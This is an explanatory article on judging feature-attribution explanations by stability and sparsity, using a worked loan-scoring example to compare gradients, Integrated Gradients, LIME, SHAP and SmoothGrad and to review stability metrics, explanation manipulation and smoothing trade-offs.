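# Stability and sparsity as criteria for judging feature-attribution explanations

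## What does it mean to evaluate a feature-attribution explanation?

A feature-attribution explanation assigns each input of a machine-learning model a number for its contribution to one output. If a model rejects a loan application, the explanation might put most of the weight on the applicant's debt and a little on her income. Researchers began to build such explanations because many accurate models, including deep neural networks, perform too many operations for anyone to tell from the parameters why the model made a particular prediction. People in medicine, finance and law now use attributions to decide whether to rely on a prediction, to look for bias, or to find faults in a model.

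An explanation method is the procedure that computes the attributions. There are dozens of these methods, they often disagree, and anyone who builds or chooses one needs a way to judge the results. Two popular criteria are stability, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, and sparsity, meaning that a few features receive most of the attribution. A computer can score both without involving people, but it is much less clear that a higher score makes an explanation more useful to its reader.

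### One loan decision, several explanations

Suppose a bank scores applications with a model f. The input x for one applicant has four features: an income of 70 and a debt of 30 (both in thousands of dollars), 4 years in her current job, and gender, coded 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The model is a simple sum:

f(x) = 20 + 0.5 × income − debt + 2 × years − gender

Her score is 20 + 35 − 30 + 8 − 1 = 32. The bank lends at 35 or above, so it turns her down. An explanation of this decision is an attribution vector w of four numbers, one per feature. More than one w is reasonable, even though the model is fully known.

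Gradient methods start from the slope of the output with respect to each feature, which here is the feature's coefficient (0.5, −1, 2 or −1). They often then multiply each slope by the feature's value. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show that this can miss a feature's contribution. If the bank's model gave no further points for income above 60, the slope at 70 would be zero, and income would get no credit even though it had added 30 points to the applicant's score. Their method, Integrated Gradients, averages each feature's slope along a straight line from a baseline input (a black picture, for an image classifier) to x, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. With a baseline of zero, it credits income with the 30 points. The attributions always add up to the difference between the output at x and the output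 at the baseline.

LIME needs no slopes and no access to the inside of the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method. LIME makes many altered copies of the input by switching off some of its parts, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. The user also sets a limit, K, on the number of features with nonzero coefficients, since hundreds of weights would be too many to take in. With K = 3, one of the four loan features drops out, most likely gender, which has the smallest effect.

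SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players according to what each one adds. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treat the features as the players. The calculation starts from the average prediction, reveals the applicant's features one at a time, and records how the expected output changes at each step. Because the order can matter, it averages these changes over all possible orders, which number 24 for four features. For a linear model with independent features, each attribution equals the coefficient times the feature's value minus its average. Say the average applicant earns 50, owes 15 and has held the job for 6 years, and half of all applicants are women. The average score is then 41.5, and the SHAP attributions add up to −9.5, the difference between the applicant's score of 32 and that average.

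| | Income | Debt | Years in job | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 70 | 30 | 4 | 1 |
| Average applicant | 50 | 15 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Gradient | 0.5 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | 35 | −30 | 8 | −1 |
| SHAP | 10 | −15 | −4 | −0.5 |

The gradient gives the largest number to years in the job, gradient times input to income, and SHAP to debt. All the rows are correct, but they measure different things. The gradient is the number of points that one more unit of a feature would add. Gradient times input is the number of points each feature contributed, counting from zero. SHAP is how far each feature moved this applicant's score from the average applicant's.

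### Why there is no answer key

Measuring attributions from zero is risky because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, compare two identical models that differ only in whether 0 stands for male or for female. With a baseline of all zeros, the attribution for being male is 0 under one coding and −10 under the other. The same thing happens in the bank example if we let 1 stand for men instead and adjust the formula to keep every score the same. Gradient times input for this applicant's gender changes from −1 to 0, so the explanation no longer shows the penalty, even though the model still applies it. The SHAP value is −0.5 under either coding.

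SHAP is ambiguous when features are correlated. To calculate an expected output when some features are unknown, a program has to fill in their values, drawing them either from the whole population or only from values consistent with the known features. The second option spreads credit to features that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues give the example of a mortality model that did not use body mass index, where this version of SHAP still gave the index high importance because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure. This is a nuisance for someone debugging the model's code, but it may be exactly what someone needs to check whether a protected characteristic affects the model through other features.

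Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two amounts, what the applicant's income supports and what her collateral supports. If these are 1 and 3, the loan is 1. With a baseline of zero for both features, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to income, the binding limit, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced Integrated Gradients, analyze the same function without the loan example and call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

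Evaluating an attribution is difficult because there is usually no single true attribution to compare it with. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) trace disagreements between methods to the choices each one builds in, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, what to compare against, and which inputs count as nearby. They argue that asking which method is correct is usually ill-posed. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) reach a compatible result for 26 methods. All of them simulate removing features, but they differ in how they remove them, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the effect.

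*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One recalled a loan denial where bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another. In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations and were asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

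### Faithfulness, stability and sparsity

Without known correct explanations to compare against, researchers judge an explanation by properties that a good one should have. The best justified of these is faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model does. Researchers can test it by rebuilding the model's output from the attributions, for the input itself and for others near it, and measuring the error. They can also alter the features with the largest attributions and check whether the output changes as much as the attributions imply. If they have access to the training process, they can retrain the model without those features and compare it with the original.

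Altering features to test an explanation may produce an input unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the output may then change simply because the input is strange. The tests can also conflict. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an ICML paper on the weak foundations of explainability research, point out that a method can pass some faithfulness tests and fail others, which leaves open whether it is "faithful" at all. Still, all the tests compare the explanation with the model.

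Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. If a second applicant has the same file except for an income of 71, a stable method gives her nearly the same four numbers. Sparsity is how concentrated an attribution is on a few features. A vector with two nonzero entries is sparser than one with four. Chen, Subhash and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, found papers that use different words for the same property and the same word for different properties. Stability is also called robustness, continuity or low sensitivity, and sparsity is also called low complexity or compactness.

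Measuring stability or sparsity does not involve comparing the explanation with the model's behaviour. A method that returned four zeros for every applicant would be perfectly stable and perfectly sparse, but uninformative. Hardly anyone would therefore want either property without faithfulness. The debate is over whether stability and sparsity are worth having in an explanation that is already reasonably faithful, and whether they justify some loss of faithfulness.

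### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts the ways of testing explanations by how much they involve people, and most later work uses this scheme.

Functionally grounded evaluation uses a formula as a proxy for the quality of an explanation, and a program computes it without human participants. This costs little, needs no ethics approval, and suits methods that are still too immature to test with people. It shows only that the explanations have the property the formula measures.

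In human-grounded evaluation, people work on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. The bank might pay members of the public to judge invented loan files. Lay participants are cheaper than experts and easier to find in large numbers, and the experimenter can control conditions such as time pressure. The results are evidence about whether people can understand and use a kind of explanation. Whether they apply in a loan office depends on how much the simplified task left out, and Doshi-Velez and Kim list that among the open problems.

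Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation with its intended users on their real task, such as the bank's own compliance staff reviewing actual decisions. It takes the most time, expert labour and careful design, but it also gives the strongest evidence because it measures how well the explanation serves its purpose. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much human-written explanations help other people do the same task.

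### What people do with an explanation

Experiments with people need a task with a right answer. Four such tasks are common, and the loan applicant example can illustrate all of them.

In forward simulation, a person sees the input and the explanation and predicts the model's output. For example, a participant can add the SHAP values, which total −9.5, to the average score of 41.5, get 32, and predict a refusal. The prediction should match the model's output even when the model is wrong.

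In counterfactual simulation, participants reason about how changing the input would change the output. Doshi-Velez and Kim have participants work out what would have to change to produce a desired output. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which one feature changes by a set amount and the participant says whether the output would fall or not. This is close to the problem of a rejected applicant seeking recourse, a change she can make to get a different decision. The choice of attribution method matters a good deal here. The SHAP value for years in the job is −4 because four years is below the average of six, and a reader who takes the minus sign to mean that more years would hurt will answer wrongly. Two more years would raise the score to 36 and win her the loan. The gradient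 is +2, which has the right sign for this question.

The forbidden-feature task is to judge whether the model used a feature it should not use. Nofshin and colleagues determine the right answer by comparing the output with and without the feature. The result can depend on whether the output is a score or a decision. In the loan model, a man with the same file would have scored 33 instead of 32, so gender affects the score, but the bank would still have turned him down, so it does not affect the decision.

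In an assisted decision, a person makes the decision with access to the model's recommendation and an explanation of it. A loan officer, for example, has to judge whether an applicant would repay, so the right answer now depends on the applicant, not on the model. She could decide without reading the explanation, which is hardly possible in the other tasks. Explanations can also do harm here, as in studies cited by Nofshin and colleagues where explanations made people perform worse because they relied too heavily on the model.

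### How the question arises

Computed scores let a developer rank many methods across thousands of predictions without recruiting anyone. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, found 362 publications on such metrics and sorted them into 41 groups. The obvious alternative, looking at a few explanations to see if they make sense, invites cherry-picking. Also, when an explanation looks odd, the viewer cannot tell whether the method has failed or has correctly exposed a bad model.

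Ranking explanations by stability or sparsity is only as useful as that property is to the person using the explanation. Nofshin and colleagues contrast a rejected applicant, who may want just the few factors that mattered most, with a compliance employee, who may want every detail to catch even the slightest breach. Leaving gender out of an explanation of the loan decision would improve its sparsity score in both cases, but the employee would lose the one attribution she was looking for. Doshi-Velez and Kim wrote in 2017 that showing a new method is sparser than its rivals assumes that experiments with people have already established that sparsity is the right thing to measure.

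Papers on explainability seldom report user studies, according to a literature survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues. They collected 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which they date to 2023 and 2024, although their appendix also lists ICLR 2025. Of these papers, 77% proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% reported a user study. The percentages are approximate, because a language model read the papers, and the researchers agreed with 22 of the 25 answers they checked by hand. The figures also cover explainability as a whole; only 18% of the papers were mainly about feature attribution, and the survey does not give the share of user studies among those. The same procedure put user studies at about 19% for a computer-vision conference and 20% for a language-processing one. The survey left out human-computer interaction,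 where such studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues also questioned 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, most of them academics. Feature attribution was the most popular kind, with 24 users across 16 techniques. When asked about challenges, 15 people (44.1%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Twelve had used a quantitative metric to check correctness, and four had run a user study. The position paper suggests that practitioners ignore the metrics because nobody has shown that they matter for real work, and it proposes treating the value of stability and sparsity as a hypothesis to test for each task. This explanation is plausible, but the questionnaire had no question about why people had not used the metrics, and some may never have heard of them.

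## What do stability scores measure?

An attribution can change after a small change to the input, a rerun of the same explanation method on the same input, or retraining of the model. Papers use "stability" to mean consistency under any of the three. The best-known scores measure the effect of small input changes, but the effects of reruns and retraining need to be separated out first, partly because noise from reruns can affect those scores.

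### Reruns and retraining

LIME and common versions of SHAP rely on random sampling, so two runs on the same loan application can give different numbers. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) check how far a reader can trust the resulting order of the features. They run a method 50 times on one input, which gives each feature a distribution of attributions, and measure how much the distributions of two features overlap. The separability of the two features is 0 if the distributions coincide and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose debt averages 0.40 and income 0.39, and both follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. Their separability is almost exactly 1 if the standard deviation is 0.001, 0.55 if it is 0.01, and 0.15 if it is 0.05. In the last case, a single run would put the two features in the wrong order 44% of the time.

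Conti and colleagues then set a threshold and find the largest k for which every pair of the top k features has a separability above it. They explained a random forest's predictions for 50 inputs from each of four datasets. SHAP's k was at least as large as LIME's for every input on two of the datasets, and for 96% and 74% of inputs on the others. But k can also be small because the features' true importances are close together, rather than because of the method. When they simulated more features within the same range of importance, k fell.

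Retraining changes the model itself. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) compared gradients from nine separately trained models and found features that counted towards a prediction in one model and against the same prediction in another. Each gradient may well be correct for its own model. The disagreement comes from training, so a better explanation method would not remove it. Combining the models into ensembles did make the attributions more consistent.

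In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) give a method separate scores for four causes of change in its explanations: input noise, successive versions of a model, duplicated features (such as a temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit), and gradual shifts in the data. Each score is 1 / (1 + d), where d is the average change in the explanation, so 1 means no change. They also allow the scores to be combined into a single number, which loses the advantage of separating them.

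Most other stability scores do not separate the causes of a change in the explanation. If someone explains an application with LIME, raises the income by one dollar and explains it again, the two explanations will usually differ even if the dollar made no difference to the model, because LIME uses random samples. Reusing the same samples or averaging over many runs reduces this variation.

### How far the explanation moves

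Write w(x) for the attribution vector of an input x, and x′ for a slightly altered copy of x. Double bars stand for the length of a vector: square the entries, add them up and take the square root. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖w(x) − w(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

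L is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input, among all inputs close to x. This is a local Lipschitz constant. A change of 0.2 in the explanation gives a ratio of 20 if the input changed by 0.01, but only 2 if the input changed by 0.1.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched for the maximum using 200 evaluations per input, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Tiny changes make little sense for yes-or-no features, so for a dataset with many categorical features they took the maximum over real test cases close to x. Most methods were unstable. For example, a classifier gave a photograph of a dog a probability of 0.7308 for the class "bull mastiff" and an almost identical copy 0.7307, yet the two gradient maps looked very different. LIME and SHAP tended to be less stable than gradient-based methods. The shorter search can only have made them look more stable,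 since it was more likely to miss the worst case, but sampling noise may have had the opposite effect.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no value of L is ideal in itself, and they use L only to compare methods. Even these comparisons need care, as the bank's linear model shows. The model's gradient is the same for every applicant, so L for the gradient is 0. A feature's SHAP value changes by the feature's coefficient for each unit the feature changes, so L for SHAP is 2, the largest coefficient, which belongs to years in the job. Both explanations are correct, and the gradient scores better only because a linear model's slopes are constant. L also depends on the units. If the bank recorded time in the job in months, L for SHAP would fall to 1, although every attribution would stay the same. Putting all the features on a common scale first avoids this, but the score then depends on the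 choice of scale.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division:

Maximum sensitivity = max ‖w(x) − w(x′)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

Maximum sensitivity is the furthest the explanation moves when the input moves by at most r. The stated reason for not dividing by the distance the input moved is that the ratio can grow without limit. In the version of the bank's model that gives no further points for income above 60, the gradient for income drops from 0.5 to 0 at 60. Applicants earning 59.9 and 60.1 therefore get explanations 0.5 apart, and the ratio is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. For 59.99 and 60.01 it is 25, and it keeps growing as the incomes get closer, while maximum sensitivity stays at 0.5. Many neural networks consist of units with this sort of kink, so the problem is common. The drawback of not dividing is that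 the result depends directly on r, and a larger r can raise it but never lower it.

Average sensitivity replaces the maximum with a mean over the nearby inputs. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines both versions and counts only neighbours for which the model gives the same output as for x. In practice, a program samples a few randomly altered copies of x. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) normalises the numerical features, then uses 20 copies per input, with bounds of 0.01 and 0.05 on the change. With so few copies, the program is likely to underestimate the maximum.

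The mean and the maximum can rank two methods in opposite orders. Suppose one method's explanation changes by 0.1 for each of 20 copies, while another's doesn't change for 19 of them and changes by 1.0 for the last. The second method has a better mean (0.05 against 0.1) but a worse maximum (1.0 against 0.1). Pereira and colleagues recommend looking at the maximum too, since a single large change may matter where the stakes are high.

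### When distance and ranking disagree

Often a reader sees only the few most important features. Top-k overlap therefore ignores the size of the attributions and compares the sets of leading features:

Top-k overlap = (number of features in the top k for both x and x′) / k

Dividing by k makes 1 mean the same set and 0 mean no feature in common, whatever k is. Unlike the sensitivities, a high value means a stable explanation. Here are two invented pairs of explanations, each giving the shares of debt, income and years in the job:

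| Explanation of x | Explanation of x′ | Distance | Top-1 overlap | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) | (0.39, 0.40, 0.21) | 0.014 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) | (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.49 | 1 | 1 |

The first pair is about 35 times more stable than the second by distance, but it has the lowest possible stability by top-1 overlap, while the second has the highest. If the bank tells rejected applicants only the main reason, two nearly identical people hear different reasons in the first pair. In the second pair they hear the same reason, but the change matters to an analyst who wants to know whether debt almost alone decided the outcome, because debt's share falls from 90% to half. The result also depends on k, since both pairs have the same top-k overlap when k = 2.

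Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, give a similar example with images. Of two altered explanations, the one closer in distance to the original shared 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, and the one further away shared 92%. They argue for measuring the ranking of features, since people mostly look at the top ones. Their measure averages the gap between each top feature and each of the others over nearby inputs. It treats a lead of 0.01 as more fragile than a lead of 0.4, while top-k overlap doesn't reflect this difference until the order flips.

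### Allowing for changes in the model's behaviour

A model can give two similar inputs the same label by different internal routes. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, show this with a small neural network. Some altered inputs kept their label, although the activations inside the network looked more like those of the other class. They argue that the explanation should change in such cases, and propose three ratios that take this into account to different degrees:

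Relative input stability = max ‖(w(x) − w(x′)) / w(x)‖ / ‖(x − x′) / x‖

Relative representation stability = max ‖(w(x) − w(x′)) / w(x)‖ / ‖(h(x) − h(x′)) / h(x)‖

Relative output stability = max ‖(w(x) − w(x′)) / w(x)‖ / ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖

Each score is the maximum over altered copies with the same predicted label, and despite the names, a high value means an unstable explanation. The numerator is the change in every attribution relative to its original value. Relative changes make it possible to compare methods whose numbers differ in size, such as gradients and SHAP values. Relative input stability divides this by the relative change in the input, much as L does. The representation version divides by the change in h(x), the activations of a hidden layer, so an explanation can change a lot without raising the score much if the activations also changed a lot. This version requires access to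 the inside of the model. The output version needs only z(x), the raw scores from which the model picks a label, and divides by their difference rather than their relative change. If a denominator is too close to zero, a small fixed number replaces it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested six methods and a random control on credit, bail and income data. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, was the most stable by the representation and output ratios, ahead of the others by 12.7% on average. This is unsurprising, since averaging over nearby inputs directly makes their explanations more alike.

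Relative changes also have problems. A change from (0.90, 0.06, 0.04) to (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) gives a numerator of 5.67, nearly all of it from the two least important features. The reverse change gives 1.39, so the result depends on which input counts as the original. If an attribution is exactly zero, as many are in a sparse explanation, the fraction is undefined unless the programmer adds a rule to handle it.

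The output ratio is also misleading when the effects of input changes cancel out. If the bank's applicant has 2 more in income and 1 more in debt, her score stays at 32, and her SHAP values for the two features correctly move from 10 and −15 to 11 and −16. The numerator is only 0.12, but the change in output is zero. With a minimum denominator of 0.001, the ratio is 120, which makes an accurate explanation look extremely unstable.

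### Which changes count, and how to compare the results

The evaluator also decides how to alter the inputs. *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) tested four methods on image classifiers, using a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, extra brightness, random noise and heavy JPEG compression. Its score, FASS, is the average of three measures, each with a maximum of 1. The first two compare the attribution maps for the original and altered images, one by spatial pattern and the other by the ranking of all their values. The third takes the locations of the top 100 values in each map and divides the number found in both sets by the number found in either.

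On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.72, Integrated Gradients 0.46, GradientSHAP (a gradient-based version of SHAP) 0.43 and LIME 0.33. Grad-CAM draws its map from a late layer of the network, on a grid as coarse as 7 by 7, and then enlarges it to cover the picture. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that this coarseness absorbs small changes. The separate measures are more informative than the average. Grad-CAM scored 0.97 on ranking but only 0.31 on the top 100, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.60 on ranking and 0.06 on the top 100. Their formula for ranking rescales the correlation so that 0.5 means no correlation, so a score of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2.

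Stability was lower under rotations and shifts (0.50) than under changes in brightness and noise (0.56). Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar conclude that tests with noise alone make methods look too stable. But FASS compares the maps position by position without first rotating the second map back, so an explanation that rotated perfectly with the object would still lose points.

FASS counts only pairs of images for which the classifier's top class stays the same, because otherwise it would compare explanations of two different predictions. In some conditions, this excluded up to 99% of pairs. Shifting the image changed the most predictions, leaving only 0.1% the same on average. These extreme figures come from CIFAR-10 and COCO, which were a poor fit for the classifiers. For CIFAR-10, the researchers enlarged tiny images sevenfold and kept ImageNet's output categories. For COCO, they attached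 a new output layer and did not train it for the task. The published rates of unchanged predictions also conflict. The highest rates listed for each alteration would limit any dataset's average to 41%, but the paper reports 63% for ImageNet, possibly because the breakdown by alteration leaves ImageNet out.

The case for filtering does not depend on these numbers, and filtering appears in earlier work. Bhatt et al. and Agarwal et al. include it in their formulas, whereas Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola mention it only in their text. Requiring the same label is a weak condition, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge, because the model's confidence can drop sharply without changing the top class.

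With images, top-k overlap can fall close to zero if every important pixel moves one place to the left, even though the map looks the same to a person. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, found that random noise can appear as damaging by this measure as an attack designed to distort explanations. They instead count a pixel as matched if it lies within a small window around one of the other map's top pixels. For one photograph of a flower, the plain overlap of the top 1,000 pixels was 0.14. It rose to 0.25 or 0.37 with a distance of one pixel, depending on which map had the windows, and to 0.40 or 0.62 with two. On two datasets of small, simple images, allowing a distance of one pixel raised the average overlap from about 40% to over 90%.

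The criticism is sound, but the higher scores are partly automatic, since a wider window can never lower the score. Kamath and colleagues go up to a distance of three pixels, which means 7 by 7 windows. Placed around 1,000 scattered pixels, these windows can cover up to 49,000 of the 50,176 positions in a 224 by 224 picture. They also report a survey in which 70% of responses agreed with their measure rather than plain overlap. However, they counted a response as agreement even if the person found the two maps dissimilar, as long as both seemed related to the image, so the survey is weak evidence that people see the maps as the same.

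### Soft stability

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) define stability differently in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*. They keep only the features that an attribution ranks as most important, hide the rest of the input and record the model's prediction. Then they reveal up to r more features at random and check whether the prediction stays the same. The explanation's soft stability is the share of such additions that leave the prediction unchanged. Hard stability, which is older and stricter, requires the prediction to stay the same for every possible addition of up to r features. In one of their examples, the patches that LIME selected were enough for a classifier to recognise a loggerhead sea turtle, but revealing three more changed the prediction to coral reef.

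Soft stability keeps the input and the explanation fixed and compares the model's predictions, whereas the scores described so far alter the input and compare two explanations. It is closer to a test of faithfulness, and its results can be quite different from those of the other scores. On ImageNet pictures, LIME and SHAP had higher soft stability than the gradient-based methods, although LIME had the lowest FASS score of the four methods in that test. For a language model, Jin and colleagues found little difference between methods.

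Soft stability is easy to estimate. About 740 random additions are enough to get within five percentage points of the true share with 95% confidence, however many features there are. But a high value does not mean that the selected features account for the model's actual decision, because soft stability compares the predictions after each addition with the prediction from those features alone. Suppose an explanation of the loan refusal selects only income, and average values stand in for hidden features (Jin and colleagues set them to zero). The applicant's score is then 51.5, and the bank would lend. Revealing any one other feature keeps the score above 35, so the soft stability for r = 1 is 100%, even though the bank turned her down.

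## Should an explanation stay the same when the input changes slightly?

Stability scores penalize a method whenever its explanation changes. This makes sense if a small change to the input shouldn't change the explanation, and there are good reasons to want that. But a model can rely on different features for two nearly identical inputs, and an explanation that stays the same is then wrong about at least one of them.

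### Similar cases, similar reasons

*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) describes two patients with the same diagnosis, identical symptoms and similar demographics. A clinician would expect the model to have relied on similar factors for both. For decisions about people, this becomes an argument about fairness. If a bank refuses two applicants whose incomes differ by a dollar, and cites debt in one case and job history in the other, both may suspect that the reasons are arbitrary. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) states the usual reasoning as a principle that similar users should get similar options for recourse, but shows that this principle can be impossible to satisfy.

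Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a different argument, about whether an explanation also applies to nearby inputs. Someone who learns that each extra $1,000 of debt lowers her score by a point will want to use that number next month, when her debt has changed a little. She can do so only if the number stays roughly constant around her present file. If it does, she can use the explanation in place of the model for small changes. This is a sensible goal, but a faithfulness test on nearby inputs checks for it more directly, because an explanation could stay constant and still predict badly.

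*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that without robustness, conflicting interpretations of the same behaviour can coexist, and that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful explanations. It concedes that stability could vary a lot depending on how faithfulness is measured.

### Manipulating an explanation

An unstable explanation is also a security problem, because somebody can change it on purpose. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) searched for changes to a picture that were too small to see and altered the attributions as much as possible without changing the predicted label. Their program took up to 300 small steps, each in the direction that most increased the difference between the old and new attributions. It then kept the version whose attributions had changed most while the label stayed the same.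 In one example, a network correctly recognised a trailer truck before and after the attack, but the region marked as most important moved to a cloud above it. Ghorbani and colleagues worry about a doctor who uses attributions to choose the site of a biopsy.

Random noise alone also changed the maps. In a test on 512 ImageNet pictures, with noise of the same size as the attack, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three attribution methods. Exact pixel overlap overstates such changes, but the targeted attacks moved the attributions to different objects.

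Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and chose the new explanation in advance. Write t for the attribution map the attacker wants. The attacker looks for an altered picture x′ that minimises

‖w(x′) − t‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

The first term penalizes differences between the explanation and the target, the second penalizes changes in the network's outputs, and γ sets the balance between them. This method gave a picture of a dog the explanation of a picture of a cat, and gave another picture a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 pictures for each of six explanation methods. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was around 0.001.

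Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this instability to the curvature of the model. All the inputs that give a particular output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a small step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. The curvature is infinite at the kinks in a neural network. They therefore compute the explanation from a copy of the network with rounded kinks, which makes manipulation harder and recovers much of the original explanation. Averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does, has a similar effect but takes longer.

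### A correct explanation that changes completely

A method that gives every applicant the same four attribution scores meets all of these demands but is useless, so stability is not enough. More stability is not necessarily better than less, either, and we can show this with a very small model.

Suppose a lender judges couples only by the higher of their two incomes:

f(x) = max(x₁, x₂)

Incomes are in units of $100,000. Couple A has (1.01, 1.00) and couple B has (1.00, 1.01), so the output is 1.01 for both. For couple A, the gradient is (1, 0), because a small raise for the first partner increases the output by the same amount and a small raise for the second doesn't change it. For couple B, the gradient is (0, 1). Both explanations are exactly right. Yet the inputs are only 0.0141 apart and the gradients are 1.41 apart, so the Lipschitz ratio is 100, which makes the explanations look very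 unstable.

SmoothGrad is much more stable. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 ($10,000), the weight on the first income is the probability that it is the higher one after the noise is added. For couple A, the weights are 0.528 on the first income and 0.472 on the second, and for couple B they are swapped.

| Method | Couple A | Couple B | Lipschitz ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (1.01, 0) | (0, 1.01) | 101 |
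| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.1 | (0.528, 0.472) | (0.472, 0.528) | 5.6 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | (0.51, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.51) | 1 |
| Same weights for everyone | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 |

The lower the ratio, the harder it is to see whose income the lender used. If the lender requires 1.10, Couple A could reach it by raising the first partner's income by $9,000. If they raised both incomes in SmoothGrad's proportions, the second partner would also have to earn about $8,000 more, which would not help them reach 1.10.

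The Shapley value is stable for a different reason. Either income alone would give almost the full output, so nearly equal credit correctly describes how much each income contributed, though it doesn't help a couple who want to know whose raise would change the output. A stability score cannot distinguish this case from SmoothGrad's, where the stability comes from smoothing the model.

### What smoothing costs

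Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model. A robust model therefore gives robust explanations with no added trade-off. They combine a non-robust model with a kernel, which in effect replaces each output with a weighted average of nearby outputs, and prove that this makes the explanations strictly more robust. They also argue that this smoothing can make the explanations less faithful, and prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad. Their experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory. An earlier paper, *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks*, also found that making saliency maps robust reduces accuracy.

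In the couples example, SmoothGrad's weights are the exact gradient for a lender who adds random noise to both incomes before taking the higher, then averages the results. They only approximate the gradient for the real lender, so they are less faithful to it. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, define this discrepancy as the "explanation gap" and measure it for several methods. They point out that image networks sometimes rely on individual pixels. A smooth map looks better but can hide this reliance.

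More noise makes an explanation more stable but less accurate. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove an upper bound on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz ratio that is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the noise. In *On the Trade-Off between Stability and Fidelity of Gaussian-Smoothed Saliency Maps*, Ye and Farnia (2024) prove an upper bound on SmoothGrad's distance from the original gradient that is directly proportional to the same standard deviation. If the noise for couple A doubles to 0.2, the ratio halves to 2.8, and the weights become 0.514 and 0.486.

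However, both the distance used by Ye and Farnia and the faithfulness measure used by Tan and Tian favour the unsmoothed gradient. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (2024) notes that when the noise is Gaussian and the comparison uses ordinary distance, Tan and Tian's measure amounts to matching the gradient. Any method that moves away from the gradient then scores worse on that measure.

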